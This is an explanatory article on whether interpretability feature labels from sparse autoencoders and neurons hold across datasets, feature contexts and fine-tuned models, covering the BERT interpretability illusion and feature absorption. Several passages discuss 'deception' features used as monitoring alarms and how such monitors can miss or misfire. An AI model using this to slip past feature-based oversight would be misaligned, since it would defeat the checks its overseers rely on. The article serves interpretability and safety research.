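# Does a learned feature mean the same thing outside the context where it fires?

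## What a feature label claims

A neural network such as a language model turns its input into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of such networks, look for units in those numbers that seem to stand for something a person can name, such as French text or a dog's snout. They call such a unit a feature and its short description a label. They base most labels on the inputs that make the feature respond, and some on what the model does when they switch the feature on. People then rely on the labels in other settings. For example, they steer a chatbot with a feature found in web text, or set an alarm to go off when a feature labelled "deception" responds. Whether a label from one setting holds in another has to be tested, and the experimental results so far are mixed.

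### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for every token, often several thousand numbers long. These vectors are the model's activations. They change with each input, while the weights learned in training stay fixed. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Many image models work similarly, with image patches in place of tokens.

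Some neurons can be labeled individually. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has neurons in its early layers that respond to curves and little else. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) proposes that this happens because a network can store more features than it has dimensions if it gives each feature a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, an active feature makes others look slightly active too. This interference is usually tolerable because most features are off most of the time.

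*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example. Two features, f₁ and f₂, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means that f₁ is on, and a negative h means that f₂ is on. But when both are on, h = 0, the same as when both are off, and no later computation that uses only h can distinguish the two cases. If each feature is independently on for one input in a hundred, both are on for one input in ten thousand. Such collisions are rare enough that they add little to the training loss and a person inspecting examples may never see one.

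### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along unknown directions, somebody has to find the directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. It rewrites an activation vector x in two steps:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

The vector z has one entry for each feature in the SAE's dictionary, and usually has many more entries than x. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. W_enc and W_dec are learned weight matrices, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. Training pushes the reconstruction x̂ towards x, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps few features active at once.

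Each feature i therefore has two vectors. The SAE multiplies x by the encoder vector, column i of W_enc, to compute the activation z_i, which determines whether the feature fires and how strongly. The decoder vector d_i, row i of W_dec, is what the feature adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe the encoder vector as reading from the model and the decoder vector as writing into it, and they treat a feature as the pair. The two vectors can point in different directions.

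*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that the method scales to a production model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The paper's SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The features are numbered but not named, because the training objective rewards only reconstruction and sparsity.

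### How researchers make a label

Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the examples that activate it most strongly, asking a person or a language model what they have in common, and scoring the answer. The protocol in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) is typical of the early work. It takes a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of a web-text collection, keeps the 20 fragments on which the feature fires most strongly, and shows five of them to GPT-4 with the activation on each token. GPT-4 proposes a label. A language model then uses the label to predict the feature's activations on other fragments, and the label is scored by how well the predictions match the real activations. For image models, researchers sometimes construct an artificial image that activates the feature as strongly as possible (activation maximisation)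 instead of collecting real ones.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a larger pipeline on the same plan. They recorded activations over 10 million tokens and showed Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, 40 excerpts per feature. For one of their scores, detection, they gave a model the label and asked it which excerpts make the feature fire. They also found that top-activating examples alone tend to produce a precise label that fits those examples but fails on weaker activations, while sampling evenly across all strengths can produce a label too vague to be useful. Weaker activations can be on different things from the strongest ones, as with the feature that Templeton and colleagues labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", which fires most strongly on the bridge itself and more weakly on similar bridges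 and other tourist attractions.

An inaccurate label can still score well. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labelled "years 2000 and 2001". The scoring method it examines used ten text samples, five top-activating and five random. The top-activating samples all contain "2000", and a random one will hardly ever contain "2001", so the error in the label almost never lowers the score. Huang and colleagues then tested 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, whose GPT-4 labels had scored 0.8 or more. They wrote new sentences to fit each label and also searched a corpus for text that made the neuron fire. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the test sentences that fitted the label, and only half of the sentences on which they fired fitted it. Neurons are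 generally messier than SAE features, but the weakness in the scoring does not depend on the kind of unit.

### Steering, ablation and blank inputs

Looking at examples only shows when a feature fires. To learn what it does, researchers change it while the model runs. In steering they add a multiple of the decoder vector to the activations:

x′ = x + αd_i

The number α sets the strength. Some versions change z_i and run the SAE's decoder instead. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) raises z_i by a chosen factor times the largest activation of any feature on the prompt, then gives the model the decoded result. This is nearly the same, except that the decoded result omits whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

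Ablation sets the feature's activation to zero and leaves everything else as it was. This amounts to subtracting the feature's own contribution:

x′ = x − z_i d_i

When a feature doesn't fire, z_i is already zero, so ablation changes nothing. Ablation can therefore test a feature only on inputs that make it fire. Steering works on any input, including those where the feature wouldn't fire on its own, which makes it more flexible but harder to interpret.

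A blank input is an empty prompt or a uniform image, which researchers use so that the steered feature supplies most of the content:

x′ = x_blank + αd_i

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) add the feature's decoder vector at every position in a white image. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) go further in *One-Step is Enough*. They give an image generator an empty prompt, switch off every other feature in the block of layers where they intervene, and scale up the chosen feature to make up for the missing ones.

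### Trigger and effect

Labeling a feature "deception" implies two claims. The first is that the feature fires when deception is present in the input and not otherwise. The second is about how the model's later computation or output changes when someone raises or removes the feature. For example, steering with a deception feature should make the model deceive, or at least write about deceiving.

Templeton and colleagues tried to establish both "specificity" and "influence on behavior" for a handful of features. To test specificity, they had another model rate roughly 1,000 activations of each feature against its label. To test influence, they held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. They point out that the label came only from text where the feature was active, while the steering took place where it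 was inactive. In this case, the label still applied outside the contexts it came from, though they had picked these features for being easy to interpret.

A learned feature need not mean the same thing outside the context where it fires. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) points out that researchers discover features by observation but use them by intervention. Natural prompts show how a model responds only along the directions in which its activations naturally vary, and steering can push the activations in other directions. Two models could behave identically on every observed prompt but respond in opposite ways to the same push. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a real feature that fires on business text but pushes the output towards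 war. Claims about what a feature fires on and claims about what it does to the output therefore need separate evidence. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. Showing that a feature's value can be read from the activations supports a claim near the bottom, while a claim about causal use is on the fifth level and needs an intervention.

The label "deception" is also vague about what triggers the feature. It might fire when the model reads about a con artist, or when the model itself is about to write something false. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of the lying and deception features they found, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. Top-activating examples from web text mostly show someone other than the model lying.

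### Three meanings of "context"

Whether a label holds "in a new context" depends on what has changed, and the literature uses the word for at least three things.

"Context" most often means the dataset. Someone labels a feature using one body of text or images, then applies the label to another. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift. Even whether a feature fires can depend on the dataset. Paulo and colleagues studied an SAE with 131,000 features per layer for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model. On one web-text sample, 15% of the features never fired, compared with 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data.

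Context can also mean the other features active at the same moment. Elhage and colleagues call a network decomposable if the meaning of each feature does not depend on the values of the others. They rank this as the most important property for understanding a network piece by piece, and hypothesize that real networks have it. The formula h = f₁ − f₂ shows how decomposability can fail in practice even when each feature has a clear meaning on its own. A blank input is an odd context in this sense because it removes most of the other features that are normally active alongside a given feature.

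Finally, the model itself can change. When developers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on narrower data, they often keep using an SAE trained on the earlier version. The SAE's encoder and decoder vectors stay fixed while the model's weights change. Sometimes this does little harm. For example, the SAEs that Surkov and colleagues trained on the image generator SDXL Turbo also reconstructed the activations of its parent model, SDXL, with no further training.

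### False alarms, misses and changed effects

Suppose a feature is labeled "medical emergency". Its top-activating examples are news stories and forum posts about heart attacks, strokes and overdoses. When researchers steer the model with it on ordinary prompts, the model produces text urging the reader to call an ambulance. The label seems to describe both what activates the feature and how the feature affects the output.

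Now a company runs the feature over its engineers' chat. It fires on "the database is crashing, triage the critical ones first". This is a false alarm, because the feature fires when what its label describes is absent. The original examples could not have revealed it because they included no messages from engineers.

False alarms can also outnumber correct ones when a detector's feature behaves exactly as before but what it detects is rarer. Suppose the feature fires on 99% of real emergencies and on 0.5% of everything else. On a medical forum where one post in ten describes an emergency, about 96% of its alarms are right. In general chat, where one message in a thousand describes an emergency, about 17% are right.

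A miss is the opposite error, in which the feature stays off when the labelled thing is present. For example, a user writes that Dad's face has gone droopy on one side and he is talking funny, but he is probably just tired. The message describes a likely stroke without using any of the words that filled the top examples, and the feature stays off. A miss could also happen if the model stored "medical emergency" and "video games" along opposite directions. If a user reported that a friend collapsed during a video game match, both features should be on, but they would cancel each other out.

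The usual method, listing the inputs that activate a feature, leaves out inputs that should have activated it but did not. To find these misses, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write ten new texts resembling each feature's activating examples and counted how many made the feature fire. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters judged 79% of a sample of the failed texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% for actual activating text, so poor imitation does not explain why the features didn't fire. Most of the features fired on more than half of their new texts, but those texts stay close to the original examples, and a message about Dad's droopy face would be a harder test.

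The third failure is a changed effect. For example, a hospital might fine-tune the model to assist its emergency doctors. The feature still fires on heart attacks and strokes, as the label says, but raising it now produces drug doses instead of advice to call an ambulance, because the users are the doctors treating the patient. A monitor that only checks whether the feature fires would still work. But a developer who trusted the label from before the fine-tuning and turned the feature up to make the model more cautious would get drug doses instead.

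## BERT neurons that seem to mean different things in different datasets

The simplest way to test a feature's label is to look at the same feature on different text, without changing the model. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using BERT, a Google language model that turns sentences into vectors. Many neurons seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset, but often seemed to have a different, equally clear meaning on another.

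### What the researchers did

BERT puts a special token in front of every sentence, and the final-layer vector at that token is often used as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this vector from a standard BERT model with no fine-tuning. Each sentence is then a point in a 768-dimensional space, and each neuron is one of the coordinates.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" uses 624,712 pieces of text from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset called QNLI, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. For each direction v, it ranks the sentence vectors x in each dataset by the dot product ⟨x, v⟩ and takes the top ten. For a neuron, v is 1 in that neuron's position and 0 everywhere else, so the dot product is the neuron's activation. The paper also ranks sentences along random directions, and draws random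 sets of ten sentences as a control.

Two people looked at each set and noted anything the sentences had in common, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. They knew which dataset each set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both people found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
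| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns were fairly strong, covering almost seven of the ten sentences on average for both neurons and random directions, but the same pattern rarely appeared in more than one dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets, after merging patterns that meant the same thing. That figure is rough because each dataset had only five to eight neuron sets.

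Neuron 221 shows what this looks like:

| Dataset | What the top sentences are about | Label they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | The meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears | Song meanings |
| Wikipedia passages (QNLI) | A stadium plan, a pilot ramming a bomber and a record contract, each starting with a date | Historical events, or opening dates |
| Novels | Characters taking a document from a briefcase, a card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat | Taking out an object |

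People found patterns along random directions as often as along neurons, although there is no particular reason to expect a random direction to mean anything. A shared theme in a direction's top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that direction to represent the theme.

### Why the patterns change

BERT neurons seem to change meaning between datasets partly because each dataset covers a narrow range of language. The four datasets form separate clusters in BERT's space, and a linear classifier could usually tell from a sentence's vector which dataset it came from. A neuron's top sentences therefore come from a different region in each dataset. They can also differ in how strongly they activate the neuron. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared datasets in pairs, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from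 one dataset activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other, so a top example in one dataset could rank only in the middle of a larger collection.

This explains why the patterns differ. A likely reason they appear at all is that BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction are likely to be neighbours and share a topic. To test this, the researchers compared the distances among the top ten sentences with the distances from each to its nearest neighbours. The two distributions overlapped more for directions with a pattern (0.026) than for those without one (0.010). Both overlaps are small on a scale that runs to 1, but the difference is statistically significant. People's eagerness to find patterns probably contributed too, since the most generous annotator found 1.6 patterns per set and the strictest found 0.56.

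The illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most unusual 10% of sentences, so a few strange sentences were not the whole cause. They were a plausible cause because one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top sentence for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of the top places.

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept. For a global concept, moving in a certain direction leads to more sentences about the concept from any starting point. For a dataset-level concept, this is true only within the region where one dataset lies. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no such direction.

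A made-up example shows how a dataset-level direction can mislead. Suppose each sentence vector has only two numbers, and a neuron's activation is the first.

| Corpus | Sentence | Vector | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Football match report | (4, 3) | 4 |
| Newspaper | Recipe | (2, 2) | 2 |
| Newspaper | Court report | (1, 4) | 1 |
| Government archive | Statute | (5, −3) | 5 |
| Government archive | Census summary | (2, −4) | 2 |
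| Government archive | Grant to a sports club | (1, −2) | 1 |

Someone who reads the newspaper would label the neuron "sport", and someone who reads the archive would label it "law". Each label fails in the other corpus, where the sentence that fits it activates the neuron least. The label "sport or law" also fails, because the recipe activates the neuron more than the court report does.

BERT does seem to have some global directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs. Multiplying the four rates gives about 0.5%, the share expected if the datasets were independent, so some relationships do carry over. Still, only about one in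 fourteen of the relationships in a typical dataset held in all four. The tokens involved most often were a quotation mark and words such as "can", "is" and "was", which are much less interesting than song meanings.

The strongest activation also depends on which inputs are available. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) used activation maximisation to create artificial one-word inputs for 924 BERT neurons. These inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the real word that activated each neuron most. The artificial inputs were not close to any real word, so they may reveal little about what the neurons do on ordinary text, but they show that real words reach only a small part of a neuron's possible range.

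### Are SAE features any better?

One reply is that neurons are the wrong things to label. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand because many are polysemantic, such as one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Random directions are not a fair substitute for SAE features either, since an SAE learns its directions from the model's activations. The second part of the reply is that researchers can now score a label across a feature's whole activation range instead of relying on ten top examples.

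Paulo and colleagues computed their detection score on 100 excerpts that activated a feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that did not. They made the neurons sparser by counting only the 32 most active on each token. Even so, the median score for Gemma 2 9B was 0.59 for neurons, compared with 0.74 for features from the larger SAE. Random labels scored 0.51. The gap was wider for Llama 3.1 8B, with scores of 0.83 for SAE features and 0.53 for neurons.

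Using the whole range of activations to write the labels helped less. Those labels had a median score of 0.74, compared with 0.72 for labels based only on top examples. Labels from top examples do have trouble with weak activations, but the overall scores obscure this. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) found that the effect varies by feature. The most interpretable features stayed easy to recognise down to their weakest activations, while the others became harder to recognise as activations weakened.

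SAE features can also do much better than random directions. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) looked for features of the image model DINOv2 that captured broad categories. Only about one in a thousand SAE features (479 of 491,520) scored above 0.99 on the paper's measure of category coverage, but that compares with 6 of an equal number of random vectors and none of the model's 61,440 original units.

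Averages over all features can be too optimistic, because some features matter more than others. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the features contributing most to the total activation were less interpretable than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another. In the median SAE, the ten features that fired most often, out of thousands, supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input.

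Scoring a label across the whole range of activations also cannot fix a narrow dataset. In the made-up example, the label "sport" correctly predicts the neuron's strongest, middle and weakest activations in the newspaper. More newspaper examples would not reveal the problem, because the newspaper contains no statutes. Similar interpretability scores on two datasets also don't show that a feature means the same thing in both. Paulo and colleagues found such scores for SAE features on two large text collections, with medians of 0.74 and 0.76, but neuron 221 also looks interpretable in several datasets while seeming to mean different things in them. Testing whether the meaning carries over requires writing a label from one corpus and scoring it on another.

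### Newer tests across corpora

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, came close to repeating the BERT experiment with SAEs. They used two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and had Google's Gemini Flash label the same features separately on four corpora: the Pile (a mixed text collection used to train the SAEs), web text from C4, Wikipedia, and computer code from GitHub. About 190 features per model fired in all four.

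The average scores barely changed across datasets. On Pythia, the mean score for telling activating text from other text stayed between 0.66 and 0.69. But the scores of individual features varied widely, and stable differences between features explained only 15% of the variation for Pythia and 41% for Apertus. Some of this could be because a feature is specialised, for example in code, but that is a poor explanation for differences between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. When the researchers ranked features by how well their labels predicted exact activations, the top-ten lists for these two datasets overlapped less than expected by chance.

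Much of this variation is noise, so it doesn't prove that SAE labels fail to transfer. Scores also changed when van der Ben and colleagues drew different examples from a single corpus. For one feature, five draws produced nearly identical labels, but the correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The experiment also scored labels on the corpus they came from, so it cannot show how well a label from Wikipedia works on code.

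A more direct check, which Huang and colleagues ran on neurons, is to write new text that fits a label and see whether the feature fires. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of failed labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of feature labels. One label described web development instructions, but text written to match it didn't activate the feature, because the feature was specific to the Dart programming language. Another feature was labelled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper uses these examples to promote its own labelling method, so they show that public labels can be badly wrong, but not how often.

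*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a more encouraging example, a Llama 3.1 8B feature that fires when the model is about to produce a number or date that it has probably made up. The researchers labeled the feature using RAGTruth, a dataset for studying false statements in answers based on supplied documents. They then looked at the feature's top examples in 10,000 samples of a different dataset, which included medical conversations and German telecom statements, and found the same meaning. They also asked GPT-5 to predict the feature's activation on 24 new RAGTruth cases, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the real activations. However, they measured this correlation only on the original dataset, and checked the second using only top examples, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done.

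Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* that SAE features for recognising answerable questions also transferred inconsistently between datasets.

### Image classes missing from training

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to think about these failures. It treats a concept as a set of inputs, and a feature as the set of inputs on which it fires. A label is accurate when the two sets match.

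In an SAE with the common ReLU activation function, feature i fires when

w_i · x + b_i > 0

where w_i is its encoder vector and b_i is an offset. This inequality describes everything on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary continues into regions with no training data, where nothing in the SAE's training objective controls what falls on each side. A boundary that neatly separates sport from recipes in a newspaper could therefore have almost anything on either side of it in a government archive.

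Zhang and colleagues tested this on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, using vectors from the image model DINOv3. They let several SAE features detect a class together and counted an image as a match only if all of them fired.

One test added artificial points outside the region occupied by the real images. When these made up 20% of the data, only 2.2% of them fell inside the regions that the chosen features assigned to the image classes. But giving the artificial points more weight when choosing features raised the detection error on real images from 0.041 to 0.066 for ReLU SAEs, and from 0.019 to 0.049 for Top-K SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features on each input.

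In another test, SAEs were trained without any pictures of tench, a kind of fish, and their features were then checked for any that could still detect tench. With a ReLU SAE, 94% of the images that the best combination of features picked out were tench, but it found only 61% of the tench images. F1 combines these two measures into one score, where 1 is perfect. With a Top-K SAE, a single feature had an F1 of 0.98 when the training data included tench, while the best combination reached 0.80 when it didn't. The error for the other nine classes hardly changed.

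Zhang and colleagues use these results to separate three properties. Exclusion means that features stay off on unfamiliar inputs outside the concept, which prevents false alarms. Robustness means that they still detect the concept reliably, including on familiar data. Semantic coverage means that they detect all of the concept, which prevents misses. The features excluded artificial points well, but this made them somewhat less robust, and they covered only part of the tench class.

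The researchers warn that artificial negatives and held-out classes are different tests. Artificial points in random directions may be much easier to reject than real images that resemble a known class. A held-out class contains real images, which may share shapes or textures with classes the SAE has seen. Even the tench result is probably a favourable case, because tench was the easiest of the ten classes to separate and the researchers used labelled tench images to choose the features. Someone relying on an existing label would have no such images, and the unfamiliar inputs they meet are more likely to be new kinds of photograph than random points.

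## First-letter features that stay silent on some words

A feature can also miss common English words. Measuring such misses requires knowing every input on which the feature should fire, which nobody knows for most concepts. Spelling is an exception, because anyone can check whether a word starts with S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) uses spelling to show that SAE features that seem to mean "starts with S" don't fire on certain S words, where a more specific feature represents the first letter instead.

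### The spelling task

The main experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight Google model, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for that model. The SAEs had about 16,000 or 65,000 features each. Each prompt gave a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. The researchers recorded the model's activations at the new word.

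For each letter, the researchers then trained a probe, which is a simple classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. They trained the probes on 80% of the words and tested them on the other 20%. For each letter, they also picked the SAE feature whose encoder vector was closest in direction to the probe. There were usually one or two obvious candidates.

None of the SAEs did as well as the probes. In SAEs that kept few features active at once, the first-letter features rarely fired on words with the wrong first letter but missed many words with the right one. In SAEs with many active features, they missed few words with the right letter but often fired on words with the wrong one.

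In one layer-3 SAE, feature 6510 looked like a good detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", although the probe detected the S and the model could spell the word. Feature 1085 fired instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

Feature 1085 pointed only slightly in the probe's "starts with S" direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of that for feature 6510. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activations. Ablating it greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters, far more than ablating any other feature did. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the part of feature 1085 that lay along the probe direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect. They named this phenomenon feature absorption, because the feature for "short"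 had absorbed the information about the first letter. It is a flaw in the SAE's description of the model, since the model still encodes the first letter of "short".

### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption on the test words whose first letter the probe identified correctly. They counted a word as absorbed if none of the letter's main features fired and a single other feature, at least slightly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest ablation effect. The absorption rate is the fraction of these test words that were absorbed. A letter can have several main features because SAEs sometimes split a concept cleanly, for example into capital L and lowercase l. This kind of split does little harm because both features are easy to label.

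Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including some they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Its rate varied a lot by letter, and was higher in SAEs with more features and in those with fewer features active at once. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out words on which the main feature fires weakly and words on which several features share the absorption. The counting method also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. After that, the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so ablating features at the word has no effect.

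Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, introduced a measure without these restrictions. It adds up how much the main features and the absorbing features each contribute along the probe direction:

absorption score = absorbing / (absorbing + main)

If the main feature supplies 0.3 of the "starts with S" signal and absorbing features supply 0.7, the word scores 0.7. A word without absorption scores 0, and the SAE's score is the average over all the words the probe gets right.

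Reported rates differ widely. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 features and an average of 40 active per token. BatchTopK SAEs keep the strongest activations across a batch of inputs. *C²R* (2026) gives 0.20 for another BatchTopK SAE on the same model. The SAEBench test also counts each word in the model's vocabulary once, so it does not measure how often a feature would miss S words in running text, where some words are far more common than others.

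### Why training produces the gaps

Absorption happens because an SAE is trained to use as little feature activity as possible, and one concept often implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so a feature for "short" can represent both the word and its first letter.

Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and "short" by a direction t, where s and t have length 1 and are at right angles. Ignoring other properties of the words, the activation vector for "sun" is s and the vector for "short" is s + t. In the solution a person would want, feature 1 reads and writes s and feature 2 reads and writes t, so both fire on "short".

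With absorption, feature 1 still writes s, but its encoder vector becomes s − t. Feature 2 still reads t, but its decoder vector becomes s + t. On "short", this gives:

z₁ = (s − t) · (s + t) = 1 − 1 = 0

z₂ = t · (s + t) = 1

x̂ = 0 × s + 1 × (s + t) = s + t

| | Before absorption | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 ("starts with S") on "sun" | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 1 on "short" | 1 | 0 |
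| Feature 2 ("short") on "short" | 1 | 1 |
| Total activation on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction of "short" | s + t | s + t |

The reconstruction is perfect with or without absorption, but absorption halves the total activation on "short". If 5% of inputs are "short" and 20% are other S words, the average total activation falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Chanin and colleagues proved that every partial step towards absorption also lowers the penalty, so training can reach it gradually. Many SAEs require decoder vectors to have length 1. Feature 2 then has to fire at √2, or about 1.41, to write s + t, which is still less than the total of 2 without absorption. A fixed limit on the number of active features similarly favors absorption, because absorption frees a place for another feature.

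They also trained small SAEs on artificial data with four known features. The SAEs recovered all four when the features occurred independently, but learned the absorbed solution described above when one feature occurred only alongside another.

The SAE's general feature can weaken even when the specific concept doesn't always imply the general one. When the specific concept appeared with the general one 95% of the time and alone otherwise, the SAE's general feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs containing both. When the general concept varied in strength, the feature fired at 0.22 on inputs containing both if the general concept was at full strength, but not at all if it dropped to 0.75. A feature could therefore fire on a word in one sentence and miss the same word in another.

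### Why top-activating examples hide the misses

The top-activating examples for feature 6510 are S words, consistent with its label. Neither these examples nor a sample of weaker activations can include "short", because the feature's activation on it is zero.

Random text will sometimes include "short", but the usual scoring is unlikely to reveal the miss. SAEBench's version of the detection score uses predictions on 14 passages, of which ten are random, two are top-activating, and two come from a sample weighted by activation. The passages can be up to 128 tokens long, so one that contains "short" will probably contain other S words too. The feature fires on those, so the prediction for the passage is still correct.

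Interpretability scores can improve as absorption gets worse. Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretability scores generally rose as they increased SAEs from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, while absorption worsened in every type of SAE they tested. In *C²R*, a standard BatchTopK SAE and one trained to keep its features' directions apart (OrtSAE) had the same interpretability score, 0.9196, but absorption scores of 0.1985 and 0.0606 respectively.

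A labelled test set reveals the words a first-letter feature misses, because it includes words chosen for their spelling whether or not the feature fires on them. The probe then helps explain each miss. If the probe also fails on a word, the model may not represent its first letter at that layer. If the probe succeeds, the information is present but the SAE feature has missed it, and ablation can test whether the model uses that information.

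A way to find absorption without labels would be useful. Tian and colleagues generated new text similar to a feature's known examples, which can reveal absorption only if the generator happens to write one of the words the feature misses. *Looking for feature absorption automatically* (2025) proposes searching for pairs of features that have similar effects on the model but do not fire on the same token. A large difference between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors may also be a sign of absorption, though it could have other causes.

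### Matryoshka SAEs and other remedies

One possible remedy is simply to force the encoder and decoder vectors to be the same, so that feature 1 could no longer read s − t while writing s. This removed absorption in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, but only on simple artificial data.

Bussmann and colleagues tested a different remedy, the Matryoshka SAE, on a real language model. This kind of SAE contains several dictionaries, each nested inside the next. Theirs had 65,536 features, but the first 2,048 also had to reconstruct the activations on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on. This encourages the SAE to put general concepts in the earliest features.

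In the example above, suppose the smallest dictionary has a feature for "starts with S" but none for "short". If that feature stays off on "short", the dictionary reconstructs nothing, and its squared error is |s + t|² = 2. If the feature fires, the error is |t|² = 1, so the gap now increases the error.

Matryoshka training cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05. The Matryoshka SAE also needed only one feature per letter on average, compared with three for the standard SAE. But the share of variance explained fell from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer. Karvonen and colleagues also found that Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption of the seven types they compared, and that absorption increased only slightly as the SAEs grew.

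The smallest dictionary is in effect a narrow SAE, and the features of narrow SAEs can blend related concepts. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes why this happens. When an SAE has too few features to represent two related concepts separately, it can reduce its average error by mixing some of one into the feature for the other. Chanin et al. trained a one-feature SAE on artificial data in which a specific concept accompanied a general one 20% of the time. The feature mostly followed the general concept, but it also had a component along the specific concept, about a quarter as large as its component along the general one. A feature labelled "nurse" might pick up some of "woman" in the same way, and then respond a little to women who are not nurses.

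Hedging was much worse in narrow SAEs, so using fewer features to avoid absorption would make hedging worse. Some hedging remained even with 65,536 features. However, hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general feature's encoder vector, while absorption subtracts it, so the two can partly cancel out. The researchers gave each smaller dictionary about 0.75 times the training weight of the next larger one. Absorption stayed low, and the SAE outperformed both a standard SAE and an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on several other tests. The researchers do not expect any single weighting to remove both problems for every feature.

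Matryoshka training may also move some of the misses to the specific features. *HiPACE* (2026) argues that when the general feature already fires in an idealised Matryoshka SAE, a specific feature fires only if it improves the reconstruction by more than the sparsity penalty it adds.

*C²R*, which adds a training penalty intended to make features more consistent across inputs, reduces absorption with little apparent cost:

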